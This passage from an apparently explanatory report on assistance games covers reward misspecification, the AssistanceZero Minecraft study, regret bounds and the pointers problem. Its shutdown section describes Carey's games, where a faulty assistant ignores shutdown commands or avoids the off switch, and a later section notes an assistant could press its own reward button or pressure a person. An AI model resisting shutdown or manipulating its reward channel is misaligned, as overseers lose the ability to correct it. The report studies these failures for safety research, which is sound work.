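Any such assumption will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an assistant that assumes behaviour follows from reward by a rule f, when the true rule is g. If the true reward is R*, the assistant sees the behaviour g(R*) and infers a reward R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R*). They assume unlimited data and ask how much f and g can differ before R_h is wrong.

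An assistant that assumes people are optimal has no margin for error in that assumption. If it instead assumes they are noisily rational, it will infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one. If the inferred reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the value of β is the only part of the model that can be wrong. The tired person in the living room fails even the easier condition, because she will most likely leave a book out when the best action is to put it away.

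Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that the functions rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If the assistant's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, as long as actions make some difference to what happens. The same holds for errors about how the world responds to actions. With the noisily rational model, even arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour rule out a guarantee of any distance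 below 1.

Suppose, for example, that a reward function includes 950 for entering the kitchen and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a person with a discount factor of 0.95 these cancel, since 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. An assistant that believes her discount factor is 0.95 therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes this component. If her discount factor is really 0.94, the component is worth 950 − 940 = 10 for each visit, and an assistant that included it and planned at 0.94 would keep going into the kitchen for no reason. The problem remains even if the two discount factors are closer, because larger rewards and penalties can make up for the smaller gap.

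These are worst-case results. They rule out a general guarantee, because one strange reward function is enough to break it, but they don't establish how often an assistant would go badly wrong with real people. An assistant that favoured simple rewards would probably never consider the one about the kitchen. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the bad cases, and in their earlier paper they note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm if only one event ever carries a reward. But a designer would have to exclude the strange rewards without excluding the true one, and estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably.

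*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the same approach and gives exact conditions for the three standard human models. It again finds that the noisily rational model can rank policies correctly with a wrong β. This tolerance applies to the reward the assistant infers from unlimited data. With less data, a β that is too high makes the assistant overconfident, as with the shelved book, and its willingness to defer depends on its confidence.

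Even an assistant that expects people to be very noisy can become confident in the wrong goal within twenty evenings. Suppose the tired person wants clear surfaces but leaves a book on the table every evening. The assistant assumes that someone who wants things at hand leaves a book out 60% of the time, and that someone who wants clear surfaces does so 40% of the time, which corresponds to a β of only about 0.4. Each book left out is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under the wrong goal, so after twenty evenings the evidence favours that goal by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. An assistant that began by favouring the true goal at 100 to 1 would now favour the wrong one at about 33 to 1. This happens because the assistant treats each evening as independent evidence, when her tiredness explains all twenty.

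This confidence removes most of the reason to defer. Suppose the assistant started from even odds and is considering an action worth +10 if she wants things at hand and −10 if she doesn't. It now puts the probability that she doesn't at about 0.0003, so waiting for her approval would raise its expected payoff by only about 0.003. It would wait only if she gave the wrong answer less than 0.03% of the time.

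She could tell the assistant that she wants her books put away. If it takes a spoken request to be 99% reliable, one request brings the odds down to about 34 to 1 against the truth, and a second, independent request makes the truth more likely than not. If it gives a request no more weight than a book left on a table, twenty requests would only bring it back to even odds. If its human model includes a tendency to overstate how tidy one wants to be, it may dismiss her requests altogether.

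### Ignoring a shutdown command

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs games in which an assistant disobeys a direct command to shut down. Here the error is in the assistant's reward function, but Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem and that a wrong discount rate could cause related ones. The human recommends actions, and the assistant decides whether to follow the recommendations. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is slightly better than the safe action when θ is 0 and disastrous, at −50, when θ is 1.

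In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the assistant computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the assistant could learn about θ would change its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the human's loss from these, averaged over all cases, is 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human can expect a loss overall whatever they recommend.

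Adding an off switch doesn't help if the assistant is free to decide whether to obey it. The faulty assistant ignores the command because it still expects a reward of at least 2 from carrying on. Carey then has the programmers hard-code shutdown, so that the assistant always stops when told. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant ignores the advice, for an expected reward of 0.9. But if the assistant can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty one takes it to avoid being stopped by mistake, since people sometimes give the wrong command.

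If the programmers gave the assistant a large reward for shutting down, even a sound assistant would shut down, and the human would gain nothing. They could instead give it exactly the reward it expected from continuing from the point where it can be stopped, a proposal known as utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the assistant's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain, for instance because the assistant can use the switch's parts for something else.

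Carey chose an unusually harsh error, one that makes the wrong action look better for every θ, and the games don't show how common such errors would be. But a shutdown command is meant for cases where something else has gone badly wrong. Although the theorems behind the off-switch game still hold if the prior and the reward function are free of errors, Carey's point is that people want a switch that works when either one contains errors.

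Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in 2017. The assistant obeys for a trial period, checks whether its model predicts the human's orders, and defers permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey describes an assistant that would pass this check and still fail. Its world model treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial, but afterward it always takes the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, it ignores every later command to shut down. A brain-like agent forms its own concepts, so its programmers could not easily check that it distinguishes the actions that matter to them.

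Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system, built into an assistant that has no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks a CIRL framework could accommodate such a module. *Human Control* (2023) later gave conditions under which an assistant in a CIRL game is "shutdown aligned", meaning roughly that it shuts down whenever it can be certain that a vigilant human would ask it to. Among other things, the assistant must be able to control its own shutdown, it must know what the human has observed, and the human must never request shutdown when it isn't needed. The tired person's assistant could easily fail to meet such conditions, because anyone giving commands at home will sometimes make a mistake.

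Some statistical methods also limit the damage from a wrong model. One, safe Bayes, makes each observation count for less by raising its likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the odds in favour of the wrong goal after the twenty evenings would be about 58 to 1 instead of 3,300 to 1. That leaves more time for a correction, but the assistant still moves towards the wrong goal, and it learns more slowly when its model is right.

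The other methods widen the range of models. A designer can include many human models with different biases, or use nonparametric models, which can grow more complex as data comes in. An assistant that had considered tiredness from the start could recognise it after twenty evenings, especially if it also saw the person at weekends. Carey doubts that the range can ever be complete, because reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable. Even with a correct model, an assistant that had learned everything it could would have no doubt left to make it defer, which is the problem of fully updated deference. Adding planners to the list also makes it more likely to include the true one, but creates more pairs of planner and reward that fit the same behaviour, so the assistant's conclusions depend more on the prior over planners.

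## How have assistance games worked with human models learned from data?

Researchers can't tell people's wants from their failings by behaviour alone, but if they assign people a goal, they know what those people want and can train a human model on recordings of them pursuing it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used such recordings in *AssistanceZero* to train an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. They report that earlier games had fewer than 20.

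Earlier games had to be small because planning took so much computation. With five actions for each player and ten possible tastes, the coordinator that plans for both must choose among 5¹⁰ lookup tables for the human and five actions for the assistant, or about 49 million combinations at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the 49 million to five. Its planner uses the assistant's planned response to each human action to compute what the human would do, so it can skip the other tables. The method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, but a designer still has to specify how probable each mistake is.

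### A building game in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues made a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, in which a human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Only the human sees a transparent blueprint of the house. The blueprint is θ, and it gives one of ten block types, including air, for every position. Players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both receive +1 for each change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and −1 for each change that takes it further away. The blueprints came from houses that people had built for an earlier study, and some were held out for testing.

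Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, it got little useful feedback because most of its blocks were wrong and its reward also depended on what the human did. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, with some extra training on block types, helped slightly. But they warn that an assistant with this reward is no longer playing an assistance game and might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

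Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating moves, which requires knowing what each move leads to and what it is worth. An assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on the human and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero fills both gaps with a neural network that reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

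1. the probability of each block type at each position in the blueprint, which serves as the assistant's belief about θ;
2. the probability of each action the human might take next;
3. the assistant actions most worth considering;
4. the total reward to expect from here on.

To choose an action, the program runs a tree search. It tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the second output, works out the resulting state, and scores that state by averaging the reward over the possible blueprints given by the first output. It repeats this 100 times per decision in training and favours the actions that the search visited most. The network then learns to match the search's choices and the rewards that followed. The training program has access to the actual blueprint and the human's actual moves, and it trains the first two outputs to predict them.

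With a simulated human and unseen houses, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

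The trained network did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during play. But a version of the network without memory built none of the house.

The assistant's network learns which blueprints tend to go with which moves from training games played by the simulated human, without ever applying Bayes' rule to an explicit human model. The assistant will still misread real people if they build differently from the simulated human, so the choice of simulated human matters as much as it would in the original game.

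### Eight simulated humans

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people, each building from a blueprint. In half of the games the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers compared eight human models. Two were trained only to maximise reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model included some randomness, which made it approximately noisily rational. Three were trained to imitate the recordings, and three used piKL, which searches for high-reward actions but favours those to which the imitation model assigns a high probability.

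The table lists the two reward-maximising models and the best model of every other type. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and it is high when a model assigns low probability to what those people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed alone in 10 minutes | In 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
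| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The noisily rational model predicted people's actions worst and built much faster than they did. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it fell well behind real builders. piKL was slightly less accurate than imitation on individual actions but came close to people's overall pace. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the piKL models generally produced the best assistants and the two reward-maximising models the worst.

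They also found that an imitation model with memory predicted people better than one that saw only the current state and the blueprint. With memory, a single model can cover players of different skill because it can infer how good a player is from the first few minutes.

### Tests against other assistants and with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues next compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. The first learned to predict the human's next move from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint hidden, and acted when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The second started from that network and then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. With the piKL human, they built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26% and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. The second assistant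 had only nine games of expert help to learn from, so it might have done better with more. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, because people would find it hard to judge a single move such as a step to the left.

Sixteen study participants then each built one house five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

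Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would break others that were wrong for the same reason, as the theory predicts of an assistant that treats a correction as evidence about θ. But the study had no off switch, and every participant wanted the kind of house the assistant had trained on, so the study did not test whether the assistant defers when it is confidently wrong.

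Laidlaw and colleagues suggest doing the same with language models. Chat messages would be the actions, a large set of written task descriptions would be the possible goals, one language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a similar setup where a small language model learns over several turns of conversation with a simulated user. A larger model writes the user's intent, and the reward can come from an external judge. The researchers still choose the intents and the source of reward, and the chat format already marks which messages are the user's.

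### Learning what a signal means

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study an assistant that starts with no human model. The game lasts T rounds, and the human's preference can change between rounds. For example, the person in the living room may want it ready for guests one evening and for work the next. Each evening she sees her preference θ and takes one action, such as leaving a wine glass on the table. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the assistant in the original game, this one sees the reward, so it can learn by trial and error what a wine glass means.

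Assistance regret measures how much the pair loses while learning:

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward actually received)

Both rewards are totals over all T rounds. The best fixed pair is the one that would have earned the most, given the preferences that came up. α is the fraction of that total that the real pair has to match. Suppose the best pair would have earned 80 over 100 evenings and the real pair earned 45. With α = 1, the regret is 35. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, it is about 5.6.

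Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players. With these algorithms, regret at α = 1 − 1/e grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human communicate a new policy through a series of actions, regret grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

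The assistant's algorithm keeps a separate record for each human action of which responses have worked well recently. The human's algorithm simulates a planner that controls both players, and carries out the human's half of the plan. The total regret is at most the planner's regret, plus what the assistant loses while adapting to changes of plan, plus a small allowance for chance. The planner should therefore change its plan rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly.

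#### Why 63% is the limit

The limit comes from maximum coverage, the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many items as possible. Suppose the person might want any of 100 things, each arrangement of the room satisfies some of them, and she has only five signals. The assistant can then have at most five different responses, so finding the best pair of policies means finding the five arrangements that together satisfy the most wishes, which is a maximum coverage problem.

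A simple approach is to keep adding whichever arrangement satisfies the most unmet wishes. With k choices, each one closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total. The final gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that total, which never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a better fraction than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm for assistance games with a better α would also solve this NP-hard problem. This is a worst-case limit on computation, and trying every option can still solve a small game exactly.

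A more serious restriction is that the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. If preferences can depend on the players' earlier actions, an adversary can exploit the fact that the two choose separately. With three possible preferences and two signals, it can limit them to an average reward of at most 1/2 per round when the best fixed pair would have earned at least 2/3. Real people's preferences do respond to what an assistant does, though not adversarially. The guarantee also requires the person to follow the algorithm specified for the human, which people at home won't do.

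### Reasoning about each other in one round

In the repeated game, the two players need many rounds to settle what a signal means. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which the players can settle it in one step by reasoning about each other. In their example, a human and an assistant have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the human first. The human wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth +1 and each wrong one −1.

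An assistant that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if alone. It therefore expects someone who wants the wide shape to always place a block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape to be equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If the assistant's prior probability for the wide shape is b, seeing a side block raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this is still less than one half, so the assistant adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts with a block on top, the assistant adds one at the side and again completes the tall shape. The human therefore cannot get the wide shape.

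Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add two more levels of reasoning:

1. The human expects this naive assistant to respond, with some randomness, according to its belief. Take b = 0.2 and a moderately random assistant. Someone who wants the tall shape can expect 1.32 from a side block and 1.76 from a top block, because the top block leaves the assistant in no doubt. Someone who wants the wide shape does better with a side block, at 0.68 compared with −0.24.
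2. The real assistant expects the human to reason like this, so it takes a side block to mean the wide shape and a top block to mean the tall one.

If the assistant assumes the human is perfectly rational, one block makes it certain of the goal under any prior that rules out neither shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant "corrigible" because the human can convey and achieve any goal on the list, whatever the assistant first believed. In this report, corrigibility instead means accepting correction and shutdown, and their game has no shutdown action.

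They prove that this much reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal has its own signalling actions and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The paperclip example fails both conditions, since θ has infinitely many values but the human has only three actions, and the human sometimes gives up a little reward to teach.

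Their results are proofs and calculations for the block example, with no human participants. In the calculations, the naive assistant's confidence stays below its ceiling however rational it assumes the human to be, while the other assistant's approaches certainty as the assumed rationality increases. But the improvement depends on assuming a fairly rational human. In the case above, with b = 0.2, the probability of the wide shape after a side block is 0.31 if the assistant assumes the human's β is 1, and 0.71 if it assumes 5.

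Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention an earlier criticism that such assistants may be more sensitive to whether people actually teach. They reply that the assistant is at least more responsive to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. The block example suggests that this helps only people who know the convention. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape and 80% want the tall one. The naive assistant always builds the tall shape, so it satisfies 80%. The other assistant satisfies everyone if they all signal as it expects. If they all act as if alone, half of those who want the tall shape will start with a side block and get the wide shape, so it satisfies only 60%. It does better than the naive assistant only if more than half of people follow the convention.

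### What the designers supplied

| | AssistanceZero | The repeated game | The one-round method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system learned or computed | How people build from a blueprint, how to guess the blueprint from their moves, and how to help | Which response pays best after each human action | Which action signals which goal |
| Which input is the human | Labels for where each player stands and who last changed each block | A separate channel for the human's action | The player who moves first |
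| What counts as a human action | A fixed list of moves, placements and breakages | A fixed list of signals | A block at the side or on top |
| Possible goals | Every grid of ten block types, with sample houses for training | A fixed set, which the human's algorithm uses and the assistant need not know | Two shapes and a prior |
| Reward | Closeness to the blueprint, which the assistant cannot see during play | The true reward, shown to the assistant after every round | Points for each block under each goal |
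| Human model | Learned from 18 games with known blueprints, in piKL's case with a reward-seeking search added | None for the assistant, but the guarantee assumes a human who follows the algorithm | Assumed levels of noisily rational reasoning |

Only AssistanceZero replaced a designer's assumptions about human behaviour with data, and every recording it used was labelled with the goal. The assistant in the repeated game needs the least prior knowledge, but it has to see the person's true reward after every round. If it saw a different number, it would learn to maximise that instead.

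A brain-like agent would have to learn that its world contains a person and which events are that person's actions, but none of the three systems had to learn either.

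## Why can the reward module not simply name the human's preferences?

In a program that implements an assistance game, the programmers define a variable for the human before any learning takes place, and every other part of the program can use it. The programmers of a brain-like agent also write the reward module before the agent has learned anything, but the agent doesn't yet have a concept of a human for their code to use.

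### What the game's code refers to

The Minecraft program of Laidlaw and colleagues stores the human as one of two players, with a position on the grid and an inventory. A brain-like agent starts with raw sensory input and finds patterns in it, then patterns among those patterns, and so on. After a few months in a person's living room, it will have patterns that correspond to her footsteps, her face and her name on an envelope, and some of these may combine into a concept of her, but none of them will be labeled. The programmers could not have worked out in advance where that concept would be stored, because learning starts from random values and a second agent with the same code could store it somewhere else.

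The human's actions are just as easy to find in the game, where the program logs each one as an item from a list of more than 20,000. In the living room, a book moving from the table to the shelf appears only as a change in the camera image. Even if the agent understands that the human shelved that book on purpose and that the cat knocked another one down, this understanding consists of more unlabelled patterns, and the reward module cannot look up which of them means "she did this deliberately".

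The designer also decides what kind of thing θ is. In Minecraft it is the blueprint, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task it could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. A learned world model, by contrast, contains whatever helps to predict the person. That might include a compact summary of her taste, or thousands of separate expectations, such as that she will frown at a cup on the piano. The second possibility is more troubling because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, an agent can predict her well without separating her wants from her failings, so its model may have no entry for her preferences that θ could refer to.

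Finally, the game's code computes the reward. The Minecraft program can do this by comparing the grid with the blueprint, because the two have the same format. For the living room, programmers would need a similar measure of how much the room differs from what she wants, written in concepts that the agent has not yet formed.

### Why a simple circuit can detect sugar

A reader of Byrnes's series pointed out that a simple brainstem circuit can reward an animal for eating sugar, because it can recognise sugar on the tongue whatever the animal has learned about the world. Such a circuit could not reward an agent for increasing human flourishing, because someone would first have to find what corresponds to human flourishing in the agent's world model. They would also have to find what corresponds to "this is what she wants" before the reward module could use it. Programmers can write a detector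 for a pleased voice, but it would respond in the same way to a person who was only being polite, or to a recording, as to someone who was satisfied.

Byrnes describes the human version of this problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of his series. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. The remark hurts, and he believes the hurt comes from an innate drive to feel liked and admired. But he learned everything he knows about Rita, politics and grammar during his lifetime, so the genome cannot have wired the neurons that encode this knowledge to the drive. If the brain instead learns the connection, its learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when it is right, and something has to compute that signal. He calls this a symbol grounding problem because the learned concepts are symbols, and the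 innate circuits need some way to determine what they stand for.

Byrnes admits that the problem may have no solution, in which case his theory of the brain is wrong. But people plainly care what others think of them, so if his theory is right, evolution found a solution that works at least roughly.

A crude detector can connect an innate drive to one particular learned appearance. Goslings learn to follow a large object that they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always their mother. Byrnes suggests that a simple image detector in the brainstem responds to anything roughly mother-like during those hours and trains a thought assessor on whatever the gosling is looking at. The assessor then stops learning. This method is imprecise, since goslings also learn to follow boots and boxes, and it would not work for a person's wishes, which have no characteristic shape for a detector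 to respond to.

The same reader proposed defining agency and consciousness mathematically, so that innate circuits could steer the agent towards finding out what conscious beings want. Byrnes liked the idea but had no idea how to write code for it.

### A fixed channel or a ready-made human

In a forum post about his research plans, Byrnes wrote that much work on inferring human values seems to assume code that tells the agent how to model a human. His example was a 2018 research agenda by Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment. Kosoy replied that human actions could enter the system through specific channels, such as a person's Facebook posts. Byrnes imagined a keyboard as such a channel. Every keystroke would automatically count as a deliberate human action, and the agent could learn to predict keystrokes by ordinary supervised learning.

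This gives the reward module an a_H to refer to, but Kosoy herself pointed out that the channel could be hijacked. Suppose the person in the living room has a remote control with one button for "good" and one for "bad". A child could press the buttons, and so could the assistant. If the assistant's reward depends on the presses and it plans well, it has a reason to press "good" itself or to pressure the person into pressing it. Kosoy added that even a secure link to the person's brain would not be enough, because the agent could manipulate the person.

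She suggested that the agent might avoid such situations by quantilising, which means sampling from actions that a human might plausibly take and choosing among the better ones. Byrnes doubted that this kind of agent could make discoveries that require ways of thinking no human has tried. Kosoy expected that it could still become more capable than people. Either way, a channel provides only the person's actions. A model of the keystrokes predicts what the person would type, and Byrnes could not see how to infer what the person wants from that without going back to the unlabelled patterns.

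Programmers could instead write a model of a human by hand, including a formula for how people fall short of rationality, and insert it into the world model. Byrnes sees two ways this could fail. The agent might apply the model too widely and weigh the welfare of teddy bears against that of people. Or it might ignore the model and learn its own concept of people from scratch, as it would for any complicated machine, in which case motives attached to the hand-written model would no longer protect anyone. One commenter objected that engineers routinely build world models with both coded and learned parts, which is true of systems whose designers fix the main variables in advance. But Byrnes was asking about an agent that invents new concepts as it goes, and nobody in the exchange explained how to make such an agent apply the hand-written model only to people.

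### The pointers problem

The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined also assumes that both players describe the world in the same way. The human's reward depends on the state s, and the assistant observes the same s. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values are not a function of such a shared state.

He models a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses the action a that maximises

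E[u(X) | do(a)]

X stands for the variables in the person's own model of the world, u for how much she values each combination of them, and do(a) means that she brings a about by choice. She observes few of these variables directly. For example, she infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches her eyes. These inferred quantities are called latent variables, and they are most of what she cares about.

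She also cares about the true values of the inputs to u. For example, she wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy. But the inputs cannot be the complete physical state of the world, because people cared about things long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Some of the inputs may not exist at all, as in Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Similarly, the person in the living room might want her ferns to be happy, but the assistant's far more accurate model of ferns contains water, light and minerals, and nothing that corresponds to happiness.

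An assistant that plans with her model of the world will therefore repeat her mistakes about what its actions lead to, but if it uses its own model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to the things she values. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to work out which things in the world, if any, her latent variables correspond to. It would arise even if she were perfectly rational, so it is separate from the difficulty of distinguishing her wants from her failings.

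Asking the human what she prefers does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A few pictures show news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. Other worlds have just as many killings, but the person does not notice because no pictures show them. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they cannot foresee all the effects of those actions, and some actions would not fit their model of the world. For example, someone from before modern science could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering. Watching people's behaviour would not reveal all their preferences either, because they care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

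Abram Demski replied that designers should not impose a translation from outside. People have often discovered that something they valued did not exist, and they have views about how to respond. He proposed that the AI learn those views, along with the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, and trust its own model of the world only where those beliefs support doing so. Wentworth found this persuasive. But it gives the reward module's code more to refer to, and "what she would endorse on reflection" is even harder to locate than "what she wants".

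### Concepts that many learners share

Ghosts are an extreme case. Wentworth notes that "tree" describes a pattern found all over the Earth, and that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that studying one tree helps predict others. More generally, the natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners, including people and AI systems, will arrive at many of the same concepts because those concepts summarise real regularities.

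*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable is guaranteed to have a translation in another agent's model. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe, but explain those observations with different latent variables. Alice uses "daytime", which she can determine from the light level outside her house alone or outside her office alone. Bob has no concept of daytime, but he tracks the angle of the sun, and once he knows the angle, learning one light level does not change what he expects the other to be.

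So Bob's variable determines Alice's. If it did not, he could know the sun's angle and still be unsure whether it was daytime. He could then find out from the light at the house, and that would change what he expected at the office, which contradicts the assumption. A latent variable is natural if each observation is enough to determine it and it accounts for the whole connection between the observations. *Natural Latents* proves that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a guaranteed translation. It does not provide the translation, so agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words go with which variables.

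What the human wants may not meet the conditions for a natural latent. Her preference would have to be recoverable from separate pieces of evidence, such as her behaviour on Monday and her behaviour on Tuesday. But when the tired person leaves a book out every evening, we can't tell from either evening whether she likes having books at hand or is too tired to shelve them. The natural latent in her behaviour may therefore be her habit of leaving the book out rather than her preference.

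Byrnes first objected that honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell and daytime are hard to describe in terms of solid objects in three-dimensional space, which he took to be Wentworth's starting point. Wentworth replied that his abstractions need not be objects, and gave daytime as an example, so the objection mostly did not apply to his view. Byrnes also argues that a capable agent will form concepts that no human has and will consider plans that would change the world a great deal, such as uploading human minds to computers. To judge such plans, the agent needs concepts that still apply in any future it might bring about, and Byrnes is sceptical that anyone can define one like "corrigibility" well enough. Wentworth expects new concepts to be of a familiar kind, as snow would be for someone who grew up in a desert. Byrnes thinks that deciding whether to care about an uploaded mind involves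 consulting one's own innate reactions, which a shared concept would not supply.

Experiments have also tested whether learners converge. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance agreement and found that part of the apparent trend came from how researchers had measured it. After this correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), measures that compare whole networks mostly stopped rising with network size. Larger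 networks still agreed more about which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend in whole-network measures when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers, so they consider global convergence an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found less encouraging results in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were similar mainly in the stages that process input, not in the stages that turn it into a decision. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612 on a common measure), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. A concept such as "what she wants" is much further from raw input than an edge in a picture, so the best evidence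 for convergence may not apply to it. Similar structure also doesn't prove that two models refer to the same thing, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues.

Even complete convergence would only ensure that the agent had the concept somewhere. The code in the reward module would still need a way to find it.

### Reading the world model

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained network represent, could be one way to find the human's preferences in the agent's learned model. Byrnes supports this research as one part of a plan. He says he has met a number of people who regard it as a complete solution for brain-like AGI safety, and in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he gives four reasons to disagree. His reasons are arguments and are not backed by measurements.

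Some entries in the world model may be impossible to put into words. Byrnes's example is the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. A good model of what one person wants could easily be like that, made up of many small expectations about her moods and habits, with no single entry for the reward module to mark.

His second reason is scale, since studying one entry carefully does not help much if there are millions. At an hour each, a million entries would take about 500 years of full-time work. The programmers here want only one concept, which is easier than reading everything, but they would have to recognise it among the others and rule out near neighbours such as "what she says she wants" and "what she will put up with". If the natural abstraction hypothesis held strongly, they could find the concept once and reuse the result in later agents. The 2026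 findings support that hope somewhat where they show agreement about neighbours, but much less for the later stages of processing.

The agent would also keep learning. Suppose the programmers find the right concept on Monday and connect the reward module to it. By Friday, the agent may have split that concept into what she wants for herself and what she wants for her guests, or moved most of its knowledge of her into new entries. The connection might then lead to something else, so the programmers would have to keep pausing the agent and examining it again for as long as it ran.

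Byrnes's fourth reason is that a firm that keeps pausing its agent for inspection may lose to a less careful competitor that lets its own run at full speed. Regulation or an agreement between firms could reduce that pressure, but neither would make the inspection faster. Programmers would prefer a connection that keeps up with the world model without anyone having to read the model. The agent already has parts that learn such connections, since a thought assessor can be trained on labelled examples.

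## Could labelled examples tie the reward to the learned concept of what the human wants?

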